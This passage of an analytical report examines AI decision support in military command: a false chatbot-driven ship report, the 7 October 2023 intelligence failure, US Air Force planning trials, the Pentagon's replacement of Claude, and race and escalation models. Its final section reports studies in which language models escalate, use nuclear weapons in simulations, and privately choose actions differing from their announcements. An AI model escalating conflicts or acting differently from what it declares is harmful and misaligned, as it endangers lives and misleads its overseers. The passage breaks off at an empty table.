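Making the tool more sensitive would barely help. Even if it caught every guilty ship, only about 9% of its flags would be correct. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that figure to about 50%. If a second test with the original error rates but independent evidence also flagged the ship, the probability of guilt would rise to about 91%. A second officer who reads the same machine-written summary adds almost nothing, because reviewers who all rely on one summary amount to a single check.

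These numbers are invented, and nobody has published error rates for the chatbot in the ship incident. The analyst was also asking about a ship on which the military already had some intelligence, not one chosen at random. If that intelligence had made the starting probability 1 in 10, the same flag would be right about 92% of the time. The flag's reliability therefore depends heavily on the starting probability, which commanders can't estimate from a report that gives only the conclusion.

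### Why warning can arrive before understanding

Software speeds up some parts of an assessment far more than others. It can detect a movement, compare it with past patterns and draft a report within seconds, but finding out why the other side moved may require calls to allies, a diplomat's opinion or a few hours of waiting. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, describes the danger as warnings arriving faster than people can understand them.

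Its example is China's military exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after a new Taiwanese president took office. Taiwan could see the aircraft and ships, but faster detection would not have shown whether the exercise was a political signal, an attempt at coercion or preparation for war.

Leaders often act on a warning without knowing what it means, because they think doing nothing is riskier. They may raise readiness or send out more surveillance aircraft. The opponent sees these precautions and may mistake them for preparations to attack. Its response then seems to confirm the original warning. This can happen even when each step is reasonable and the original warning is accurate.

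RSIS argues this but cites no crisis in which AI produced such a spiral. Its historical cases show only that time to reconsider is valuable. In 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile, and Russian leaders had to judge within minutes whether it was a threat. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. The warning came quickly but without the information that would have explained it, as also happened in the false Soviet missile alarm of 1983, which the duty officer Stanislav Petrov doubted.

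RSIS proposes that leaders ask four questions before they respond to an AI-enabled warning: whether others will see the response, whether they can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows their later options. In the case of the Chinese ship, rereading the manifest would have been invisible to others and harmless. Aircraft in the air may be visible on radar, but they can turn back. Putting armed troops on the ship's deck would have been visible and irreversible. By these standards, officials checked at almost the last moment when they could still reverse a mistake with little harm.

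Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure to produce and distribute intelligence quickly, and that younger analysts may be more willing to trust the tools. One source said, "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." That probably happened with the ship, but no public timeline shows how long the report took to write or how much time AI saved.

### The attack of 7 October 2023

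On 7 October 2023, several thousand attackers led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, crossed into southern Israel. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Two years earlier, Israel had completed a new border barrier with cameras, radar, underground sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. Hamas drones dropped explosives on the cameras, guns and communications towers, and staff at headquarters could no longer see much of the border.

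In their New York Times article *How Israel's Feared Security Services Failed to Stop Hamas's Attack* (2023), which drew on senior Israeli security officials, Ronen Bergman and Patrick Kingsley named over-reliance on this equipment as one of four main failures. The equipment's collapse helps explain why the attackers got so far, but it happened after the attack had begun, so it doesn't explain why Israel had no warning.

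The official inquiries attribute the lack of warning mainly to fixed assumptions. The Israeli army's own investigation, published in February 2025, found that officers had believed for years that Hamas was deterred, preferred calm and could mount only limited raids. They also expected intelligence to warn them in time to send reinforcements. The army had obtained a Hamas plan for a large invasion, which Israeli officials called "Jericho Wall", but senior officers thought it unrealistic.

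People inside the system disagreed. The New York Times later reported that in July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, and that a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Soldiers who watched the border cameras, most of them young women doing their national service, also said they had reported Hamas rehearsals for months. The sensors had supplied useful evidence and people had noticed it, but their superiors overruled their warnings, which is a different failure from trusting a machine that raised no alarm.

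Technology did help sustain the assumptions. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, listed misplaced confidence in the barrier and in the army's ability to respond among its own findings, published in March 2025. Officers who thought the barrier would hold could more easily dismiss a plan to break through it in dozens of places. The same confidence made it seem safe to keep few troops nearby.

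The army and the Shin Bet were investigating themselves, and the Shin Bet also blamed government policy. A panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's investigations in November 2025 and found some of them inadequate. But it too described a failure of basic assumptions, and stressed that Israel had exceptionally good intelligence. Israel had not set up an independent state commission by the end of 2025.

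### The night before the attack

Base rates also help explain why senior Israeli officers did not order a general alert in the hours before the attack. On the night of 6 October, Israeli intelligence noticed that Hamas members had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. The officers discussed the signs overnight. Officials later said similar activations had happened before without an attack.

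Suppose that signs like these are 50 times as likely on the eve of an attack as on an ordinary night. An officer who puts the chance of a major attack on any given night at 1 in 10,000 should then raise it to only about 0.5%. An officer who takes the captured plan and the July exercise seriously might start at 1 in 500 and should then raise it to about 9%. These figures are also invented, but they show how two officers can reason correctly from the same signs and reach very different estimates. The error on 7 October was largely in the starting assumption, which years of contrary evidence had not changed.

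Whether a 9% chance is enough to act on also depends on the action. It's a poor reason to board a foreign ship, but ample reason to wake the soldiers at a border post, which takes little effort and harms nobody if the alarm is false.

### Would these events have happened without AI?

Arguments that AI contributed to the surprise of 7 October focus mainly on Unit 8200. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, had written a book, *The Human-Machine Team* (2021), and promoted AI within the unit. Elizabeth Dwoskin of the *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that some former insiders thought the emphasis on technology had weakened a culture in which junior analysts could take warnings directly to senior commanders. If they are right, AI contributed indirectly, by changing whom the organisation listened to. But they made these judgements after the disaster, and none of the official findings identified AI as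 a principal cause.

Israel had suffered a very similar surprise without any AI. On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked while Israeli intelligence still believed that Egypt would not go to war before it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel. A state commission later blamed officers for clinging to this idea, known as "the conception", despite many signs of an attack. The resemblance makes it likely that AI was mostly incidental to the failure of 2023. Reliance on sensors did contribute, though more by weakening the defence than by preventing a warning.

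AI played a much more direct role in the ship incident. If CNN's sources are right, the chatbot's mistake was the immediate cause of the false report, and the second use of AI helped the report pass as finished intelligence. But humans decided to prepare a boarding before anyone had checked the evidence.

Even so, American intelligence has made similar mistakes about cargo without AI. In 2002 the CIA judged that aluminium tubes bound for Iraq were meant for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy disagreed, and the tubes turned out to be for artillery rockets, but the claim had already helped make the case for the 2003 invasion. The dispute at least left a written dissent that a careful reader could find. No public account of the ship incident mentions a weapons specialist who saw the finding before it circulated, and a chatbot makes it easier for an analyst to produce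 a report without consulting a specialist.

A dispute in 1993 also gives some reason to doubt that the 2026 boarding would have led to war. The United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and US forces followed it for weeks. Saudi inspectors, with American advisers, searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China protested angrily, but there was no fighting. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because China had agreed to that search, whereas in 2026 armed troops were preparing to board a ship during a regional war.

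## Do AI tools deliver what headquarters expect of them?

AI tools produced plans much faster than people did in every US Air Force planning trial described here. The evidence that they let a headquarters manage with far fewer people is weaker, and these trials did not test whether the tools reduced commanders' uncertainty about the enemy. Most of the good results also come from exercises that used data prepared beforehand.

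### What armed forces hoped for

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) collects statements about military AI from five countries and NATO. Japan wanted AI to speed up decisions by 2027, and the Pentagon promised "better decisions faster". The Russian statement made the strongest claim, predicting that AI would eliminate uncertainty in assessing a situation and remove the influence of the human factor. Australia's 2020 statement was the most modest, describing advice on high-level strategy as beyond AI's abilities at the time.

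The third hope is that AI tools will allow smaller staffs. A headquarters with fewer people and less equipment gives off fewer radio signals and can move more easily, which matters when drones and long-range missiles are used to find and strike command posts. A War on the Rocks article argues for cutting the people who produce information while keeping those with the expertise to challenge it.

### The Nellis trial

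The best-known result comes from a trial the US Air Force ran with Canada and Britain in September 2025. Writers usually name it after Nellis Air Force Base, although it took place at an unclassified site in downtown Las Vegas. AI tools and military planners had to produce courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled Navy ship.

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the Air Force's own account, in which AI tools produced plans in under a minute and 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard. A viable plan could work within limits such as fuel and available forces, but it could still fail against a clever enemy.

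Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trial, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

- The company behind the 97% score had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.
- The organisers deliberately gave the planners unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training.
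- The data were unclassified approximations of what planners normally use, so the planners were working with unfamiliar numbers.
- None of the tools was ready for operational use.

War on the Rocks adds that the trial was a two-week sprint, far short of a full deployment.

The test also compares the best tool with typical human performance. Henley's article doesn't give the other tools' scores, the number of plans or the identity of the judges. The 97% describes plans that the software produced, not those of planners working with the software, which is how the Air Force intends to use it. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

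Even so, the tools had an advantage in recall. Both sides received about 20 pages of documents, including the chances of particular weapons defeating particular targets. People forgot or misremembered the details under pressure, while the best tools retained all of them. Real planners also get tired and face unfamiliar problems, so the stress did not make the test meaningless.

### How much time a faster step saves

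Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to develop a plan that units can carry out. If a step takes up a share *f* of the total time and software makes it *s* times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If each of the 13 steps takes 19 minutes, the whole process takes 247 minutes. Cutting one step to a minute makes that step 19 times faster, but the process still takes 229 minutes, which is only about 1.08 times faster. The real steps probably differ in length, but a headquarters that buys a tool for one step will still spend most of its time on the others.

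The Air Force tried to address this in May 2026 by linking three kinds of tool, which identified objects, matched weapons or other assets to them, and drafted plans. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, one captain said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. That gain is large, though smaller than the one on the single step at Nellis. The estimate is one officer's impression after a week's practice, and the Air Force was still analysing the data.

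### The work of checking

An earlier trial in 2025 shows why some of the saved time may go to checking the software's plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the software's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a cloudy day, which an officer would have to know both the weapon and the forecast to catch.

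The U.S. Air Force's press release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more positive, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts may be right, because people also make unworkable plans.

In a trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take an officer 100 hours. One tool in the trial was right 70% of the time before a possible fix, and at that rate 1,800 of the 6,000 would be unsound. No headquarters would check them all, so the staff would ask the software for its best few, and its ranking would largely determine which solution they chose.

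### Twenty people against two thousand

The strongest claim about smaller staffs concerns the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of the Maven targeting platform in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the corps, with about 20 people, had matched the performance of the targeting cell for urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many consider it the most efficient in US military history.

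Her account is based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on a development exercise that her team watched in June 2023. She does not say whether the match refers to speed, the number of targets or accuracy. She was writing about how the Army built the system, and she considered the details of its use unsuitable for publication.

The two headcounts may not cover the same work. The 20 people were in the targeting cell itself, while the 2,000 seem to include staff who supported the Iraq cell. At least 21 companies had helped develop the software, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises, but the 20 don't appear to include them. An exercise with practice targets is also easier than a war. The reduction may well be large, but it isn't safe to assume a hundredfold reduction when planning a headquarters.

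Despite that ratio, one of the corps's generals gave Maven a "C" in 2024 and said the corps would welcome anything better, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Army leaders hoped that Maven would help units make 1,000 good targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people made them all, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### When the staff had a chatbot

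Unlike the Air Force trials, which scored plans, wargames at the US Army War College let instructors watch how a plan affects the people who receive it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a July 2025 game about operations in the Pacific. One team could use Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The instructors discouraged the team from using it at the outset, but the players turned to it as soon as they were allowed.

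Donovan's plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The players noticed after about 30 minutes, and even then one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. They had judged everything else against the first plan they saw, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

In another exercise that month, Army strategists in training had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot, by design, reason about situations without precedent. This goes well beyond their evidence, which shows that one model failed to correct an omission its users had also made. The students did not simply defer to Donovan, since they ended with a much less aggressive policy than it had first recommended.

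Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may handle resource limits better. Anchoring is harder to fix with a better model, because staff have less reason to write a second plan when the first is more convincing.

### Three tests for a decision aid

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, proposes that commanders ask about a tool's scope, its data and its interaction with people. The Nellis trial does reasonably well on the first two, because its organisers controlled the conditions:

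| Test | What a commander should ask | The Nellis trial |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Does everyone know which tasks and conditions the tool suits? | The task was clear. People simulated the weather by hand, so the tools did not have to plan with weather data. |
| **Data** | Do the data support the tool's conclusions? | The tools used a fixed briefing package, which the best-scoring company had cleaned. |
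| **Human-machine interaction** | What can the person and the tool do well together, and where do they fail? | Officers came to trust the tools more. The Air Force published no score for the two together. |

The same tool could fail all three tests in another headquarters. AI systems often do badly when conditions differ from their training data, as shopping and traffic models did when the COVID pandemic changed people's habits. An all-purpose chatbot is especially hard to test for scope, because users will keep giving it tasks that nobody has tested it on.

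The tests also show why it is a mistake to promise to eliminate uncertainty. Probasco and colleagues point out that thousands of coin tosses can establish that the chance of heads is 50%, but can't reveal the result of the next toss. Similarly, software can reduce uncertainty about how much fuel a squadron has or where a tank was an hour ago, but it can't find out what an enemy commander will do tomorrow if he hasn't decided. Probasco and colleagues also cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

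CSET recommends that commanders set when, where and in what context staff may use a tool, and that operators in lethal operations pass an examination. Units would be recertified regularly and would record the tool's errors. All of this takes staff time, which offsets any time the tool saves.

### Where the tools have worked

Some of the best results come from narrow, routine tasks. During the Iran war, US forces used AI to lower the classification of secret intelligence quickly so that drone crews could see it, according to the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, as reported in National Herald's *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use*. The task suits software because it is well defined and recurs often, and a person can compare the edited report with the original. But the general gave no error rate, and a mistake could expose a source.

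The 18th Airborne Corps also responded well when its algorithms performed worse. Its soldiers noticed one declining as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. On other occasions, operators turned algorithms off when accuracy fell. They could do this because they knew enough to notice the decline and had the authority to act on it.

### Why results fall short in a war

At Nellis, timing began after the data had been cleaned. In a campaign, reports arrive late, contradict one another and use different formats, and staff have to sort them out while the fighting continues. If that takes an hour, a plan that the tool generates in one minute takes 61 minutes to produce.

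The enemy will also try to make the data wrong. According to War on the Rocks, opponents will probably use decoy formations and false signals, which can mislead a headquarters without anyone hacking its software. The Nellis planners and tools were given the probability that each weapon would defeat its target. A new enemy jammer would change those probabilities, and a tool that recalled last month's figures perfectly would then produce a plan that looked reliable but used the wrong numbers.

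Jamming and damaged networks cause a different problem, because a small staff depends more on its software. If the 18th Airborne figures are right and people without software are as productive as they were in 2003, twenty officers whose network failed could do about a hundredth of the old cell's work, and perhaps less if they had stopped practising. A headquarters that wants the savings therefore has to keep some people it doesn't need when the network is working, and train them to plan by hand.

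Office tools can disappoint even when nobody is attacking them. One US official said they could do as much in 20 minutes with a commercial chatbot at home as in four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, or connect it to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that results from commercial products don't necessarily carry over to a secure network.

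### The cost of replacing a model

Headquarters also depend on the companies that supply the models. Claude, made by the US company Anthropic, was the first advanced AI model approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk and, on 27 February 2026, gave the department six months to stop using its products.

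Each side accuses the other of creating an unacceptable risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued that a supplier's policy preferences were built into the model and could leave troops with ineffective equipment, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. Anthropic called its designation as a supply chain risk unlawful retaliation. On 27 August a judge in California ruled for the company on broader federal restrictions, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

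The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude shows that replacing a model can take considerable time and work. *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Military Times, 2026), a Reuters report from March, described prompts and automated workflows in Maven that developers had built with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. A contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. They were reluctant to lose Claude, which is also evidence that it had been useful.

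Accounts conflict on how the change went. In September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched "months ago". But in October, several people told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the previous week, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven. The Pentagon then said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carries the BBC's report, quotes Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official, as saying that such tools "are not just plug and play".

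The work therefore took more than seven months, which was longer than the deadline allowed but shorter than the contractor had estimated. Michael says Maven's users like newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and find Grok much faster, though in March a contractor had complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael has an interest in presenting the move as a success, and users' preferences don't establish whether staff catch more errors or fewer. After a change of model, officers also have to relearn which kinds of answer to doubt.

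Michael concedes that relying on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, and the Pentagon now uses several, which protects it if one company falls behind or withdraws. But most of these models reach targeting staff through Maven, so the department still depends heavily on Palantir. The Air Force's May trial tested a more modular design, in which software passed data between different companies' tools. Ohlund called it "true plug-and-play". Swapping tools is easier in a simulation built for that purpose than on a classified network in wartime use.

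### Why buying the software is not enough

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory helps explain why two armies could buy the same software and get different results. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which Johnson cites, Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on its financial cost and on how much an organisation must change to use it. Costs are lower when the technology also has commercial uses. Change is easier for organisations that experiment, define their main task broadly, and are too young to have many people with a stake in the old methods.

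Rich states tend to keep their lead when an innovation is expensive but needs little reorganisation, but the advantage can pass to newer or more flexible forces if it is cheap and needs a lot. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. Britain pioneered them, but its navy continued to use aircraft largely to support battleships, while the American and Japanese navies did more to develop the carrier as a striking force.

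AI decision support costs each user fairly little because companies have already developed the underlying models for civilian customers. The theory therefore predicts that many armed forces will acquire it but far fewer will benefit much. Probasco's account of the 18th Airborne Corps fits this prediction. She calls building Maven "perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one". Senior officers protected the project, developers delivered changes every 90 days in time for the next exercise, and commanders judged progress by how efficiently the corps handled targets. Even then, moving money from intelligence analysis to artillery caused friction between the two communities.

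In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) writes that Pentagon staff do essentially the same work as their predecessors in 1956, making charts, writing papers and briefing. He warns that if some teams automate and others don't, interdependent offices will fall out of step. One official told Vincent that subordinates must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it in. Such a rule will raise the number of users whether or not the work gets better.

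A weakness of the theory is that Probasco chose the 18th Airborne because it was a success, and it is easy to say afterwards that a successful unit must have had the capacity to change. A fairer test would give two similar headquarters the same software and reorganise only one of them. War on the Rocks proposes a similar test, a pilot in which one headquarters tries alternative staff designs.

### When leaders plan a war around the tool

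If a headquarters discovers in an exercise that a tool performs worse than expected, the result is mostly wasted money. The shortfall becomes a strategic problem if leaders have already relied on the expected gains to decide whether to fight or how many troops to send, or to estimate how long the war will last.

Suppose that a government values victory at 100 and counts defeat as a loss of 150. War looks worthwhile only if the chance of victory is above 60%. The staff put the chance at 50%, which gives an expected value of

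0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25.

Then the leaders hear that AI plans are "97% viable" and raise their estimate to 70%. The expected value becomes

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = +25,

and they go to war. If the true chance is still 50%, they have chosen a war that their own values would have told them to avoid. Nobody lied to them and the software may have worked as designed. They mistook a score for whether a plan can be carried out for a forecast of whether it will win.

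Probasco and colleagues quote a Russian statement that describes this possibility as if it were a benefit, saying that AI can change perceptions of a conflict's "anticipated costs and expected benefits". Their own example is Herodotus's story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own empire instead.

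The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a closer parallel. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld believed that precision weapons and better information would let a smaller force win, and that force defeated the Iraqi army within weeks. The Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, had told Congress that controlling the country afterwards would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The coalition sent far fewer, and they could not prevent looting or contain the insurgency that followed. Other decisions, such as disbanding the Iraqi army, also contributed to the disorder. The 18th Airborne Corps later took a targeting cell from this war as its standard of efficiency, but efficient targeting had not made up for the shortage of troops needed to hold the country.

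## Does AI decision support increase the pressure to move first?

A government that expects AI to win wars will worry that a rival may get it sooner. Official documents from the United States and China show this pressure to adopt AI first. The evidence that AI makes governments more likely to attack first is much weaker, and consists mainly of theory, wargames and simulated crises.

### What the Pentagon's strategy orders

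On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials and commanders a strategy for making the US military an "AI-first" force. In it, the Department of War (2026) calls military AI a race in which "speed wins", and sets deadlines to match:

- The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO, must make it possible to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. This becomes a primary criterion for buying models.
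- Seven "pace-setting projects", including Agent Network and the GenAI.mil chatbot portal, must report progress every month and give a first demonstration with users within six months.
- Each military department, combatant command and defence agency has 30 days to name at least three projects of its own that will follow quickly.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in law.
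- Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

Hegseth also told CDAO to measure how fast the projects deploy AI. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he gave the office 30 days to define the measures. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

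The strategy's main justification is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means that a system pursues the goals its users intend, but Hegseth doesn't define it or give evidence for the comparison. The public text also never mentions China or estimates how close any rival is, so readers can't tell how much a month's delay would matter. The strategy's classified annex may contain more detail.

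### What Chinese documents say

Chinese leaders have given similar reasons for haste, though they describe China as behind. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to build a "first-mover advantage" for China and listed command decision-making among AI's military uses. China's 2019 defence white paper said "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon and warned of "technology surprise" and a growing technological gap. In his report to the Communist Party congress in October 2022, Xi Jinping promised to speed up development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities.

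These texts are much more general than Hegseth's memorandum, and they don't show how quickly Chinese units must install new software. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is more specific. He says China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its adversaries. Liao is an outside analyst, but the goal he describes closely matches what American officials say they want.

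### The security dilemma

Each government's documents can give the other a reason to hurry. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's precautions alarm another, whose response can leave both worse off. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Decision support software makes the second condition hard to meet, because a rival can't count software by satellite and the same program can find either an invading column or the missile launchers that a country relies on to deter invasion.

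Suppose two states each choose whether to test their software fully or rush it into service. If both test, each gets a benefit of 3. If both rush, each gets 2 because the tools are unreliable. If only one rushes, it gets 4 from its lead and its rival gets 1. Each state does better by rushing whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1. So both rush and get 2, although both would have got 3 by testing.

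But if rushed software is so unreliable that a lead is worth only 2.5, a state should test if it expects its rival to test, and still rush if it expects its rival to rush. The outcome then depends on trust, so reassurance could help.

The argument for a race therefore depends on how much a lead is worth. Hegseth treats a lead as decisive, but adoption-capacity theory suggests that having the software early is worth less than he assumes, because an army gains little until it has reorganised to use the software.

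### How haste cuts testing

The strategy tells officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including data sharing, contracting, and testing and certification. This could mean speeding up tests rather than skipping them. Hegseth also asks for criteria for "robust experimentation" and wants operators to try tools in the field and report back within days.

Field trials are good at finding common faults, but 30 days is a short time to find rare ones. To be 95% confident that a tool makes a dangerous error in fewer than 1 case in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 realistic cases in a row without one. They would have to run 100 cases a day to finish within 30 days, and start again when the next model arrived.

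Some faults may appear only in a crisis with another major power. Staff could draft reports with a tool every day for a year, and be satisfied with it, without learning how it analyses an unusual movement of Chinese ships.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

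A simple version of the model needs three values for each state: *N* for peace, *F* for striking first and *S* for being struck first. The state prefers peace to striking first, and striking first to being struck. Let *p* be its estimate of the probability that the other side will strike. If the state strikes, it gets *F*. If it waits, it gets *pS* + (1 − *p*)*N* on average. Striking is the better choice when

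*F* > *pS* + (1 − *p*)*N*,

which is the same as

*p* > (*N* − *F*) / (*N* − *S*).

Suppose a state values peace at 0, striking first at −20 and being struck at −100. It strikes only if it thinks the chance of being struck is above 20/100, or 20%. If its rival acquires software that lets it destroy far more in its first attack, the state might value being struck at −200. The threshold then falls to 20/200, or 10%.

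Now a false warning raises the state's estimate of an attack from 0.05 to 0.15:

| | Slower enemy attack (*S* = −100) | Faster enemy attack (*S* = −200) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for striking | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Value of waiting before the warning (*p* = 0.05) | −5, so wait | −10, so wait |
| Value of waiting after the warning (*p* = 0.15) | −15, so wait | −30, so strike |

The same mistake is harmless in one case but starts a war in the other. The warning doesn't have to be very convincing. By Bayes' theorem, a signal that is about 3.4 times as likely before a real attack as at other times multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by about 3.4.

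AI decision support could affect all the terms except the value of peace. A rival's faster targeting makes it worse to be struck. A state's own targeting software can make striking first look more attractive, and if it raises *F* from −20 to −10, the threshold falls to 0.1 even against the slower enemy. Poorly tested warning software can raise *p* by mistake. When either government's threshold falls, the other has reason to think an attack more likely.

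The same formula shows how AI could calm a crisis. If reliable early warning gives a state time to disperse its aircraft, being struck might be worth only −40, and the threshold rises to 0.5. The threshold also rises when retaliation is certain. If striking first is worth −90 because the enemy can still hit back from submarines, and being struck is worth −100, the threshold is 0.9.

Real leaders don't have such numbers, and they have more than two choices. They can also raise readiness, ask allies what they see or call the other government. The model is useful mainly for showing which changes should make an attack more tempting.

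### What people do in wargames

Michael Horowitz applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *When Speed Kills* (2019). He argued that fear of losing quickly to an enemy that operates at machine speed could push states to act sooner, and that they would find it hard to judge what a rival's software can do. He drew on deterrence theory and military history, not experiments. His argument applies to decision support systems only to the extent that they shorten the whole decision process.

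RAND, an American research organisation, tested the idea in a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia in which both sides had AI and autonomous systems. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Wong and colleagues reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve. But one game can show only that such effects are possible, and there was no comparison game in which the same players faced the same crisis without AI.

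*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, 2023) reports a larger study, a crisis game with 580 human players. Some teams had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command systems, and some learned that their own systems might be vulnerable. Fear of being hacked did not give players an immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, though vulnerability did encourage some to delegate launch authority in advance or to automate it. Players with a hacking tool were more worrying, because overconfidence in it encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

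Although the result concerns cyber technology rather than AI, it is relevant to Schelling's model and suggests that a headquarters may be more dangerous when it overrates its own software than when it fears the enemy's. In the earlier example, leaders who believed that striking first was worth −5 when it was really worth −20 would have a threshold of 0.05, even against the slower enemy.

### What language models do in simulated crises

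*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, 2024) put five language models in charge of imaginary countries. Each simulation had eight countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in a few runs they used nuclear weapons. The most extreme, GPT-4-Base, had not been through the training that makes commercial chatbots safer. These models are now obsolete, so the study matters mostly for the method it introduced.

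Later that year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they changed significantly with the details of the scenario.

A 2025 benchmark by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation significantly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also tended to recommend less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. So a headquarters that replaces its model every few months may change how aggressive its advice is without noticing.

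Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the most detailed of these simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once. On every turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They moved simultaneously, so neither side could see the other's action before choosing its own. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

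All the games involved nuclear threats or alerts by at least one side, and the models went further surprisingly often:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
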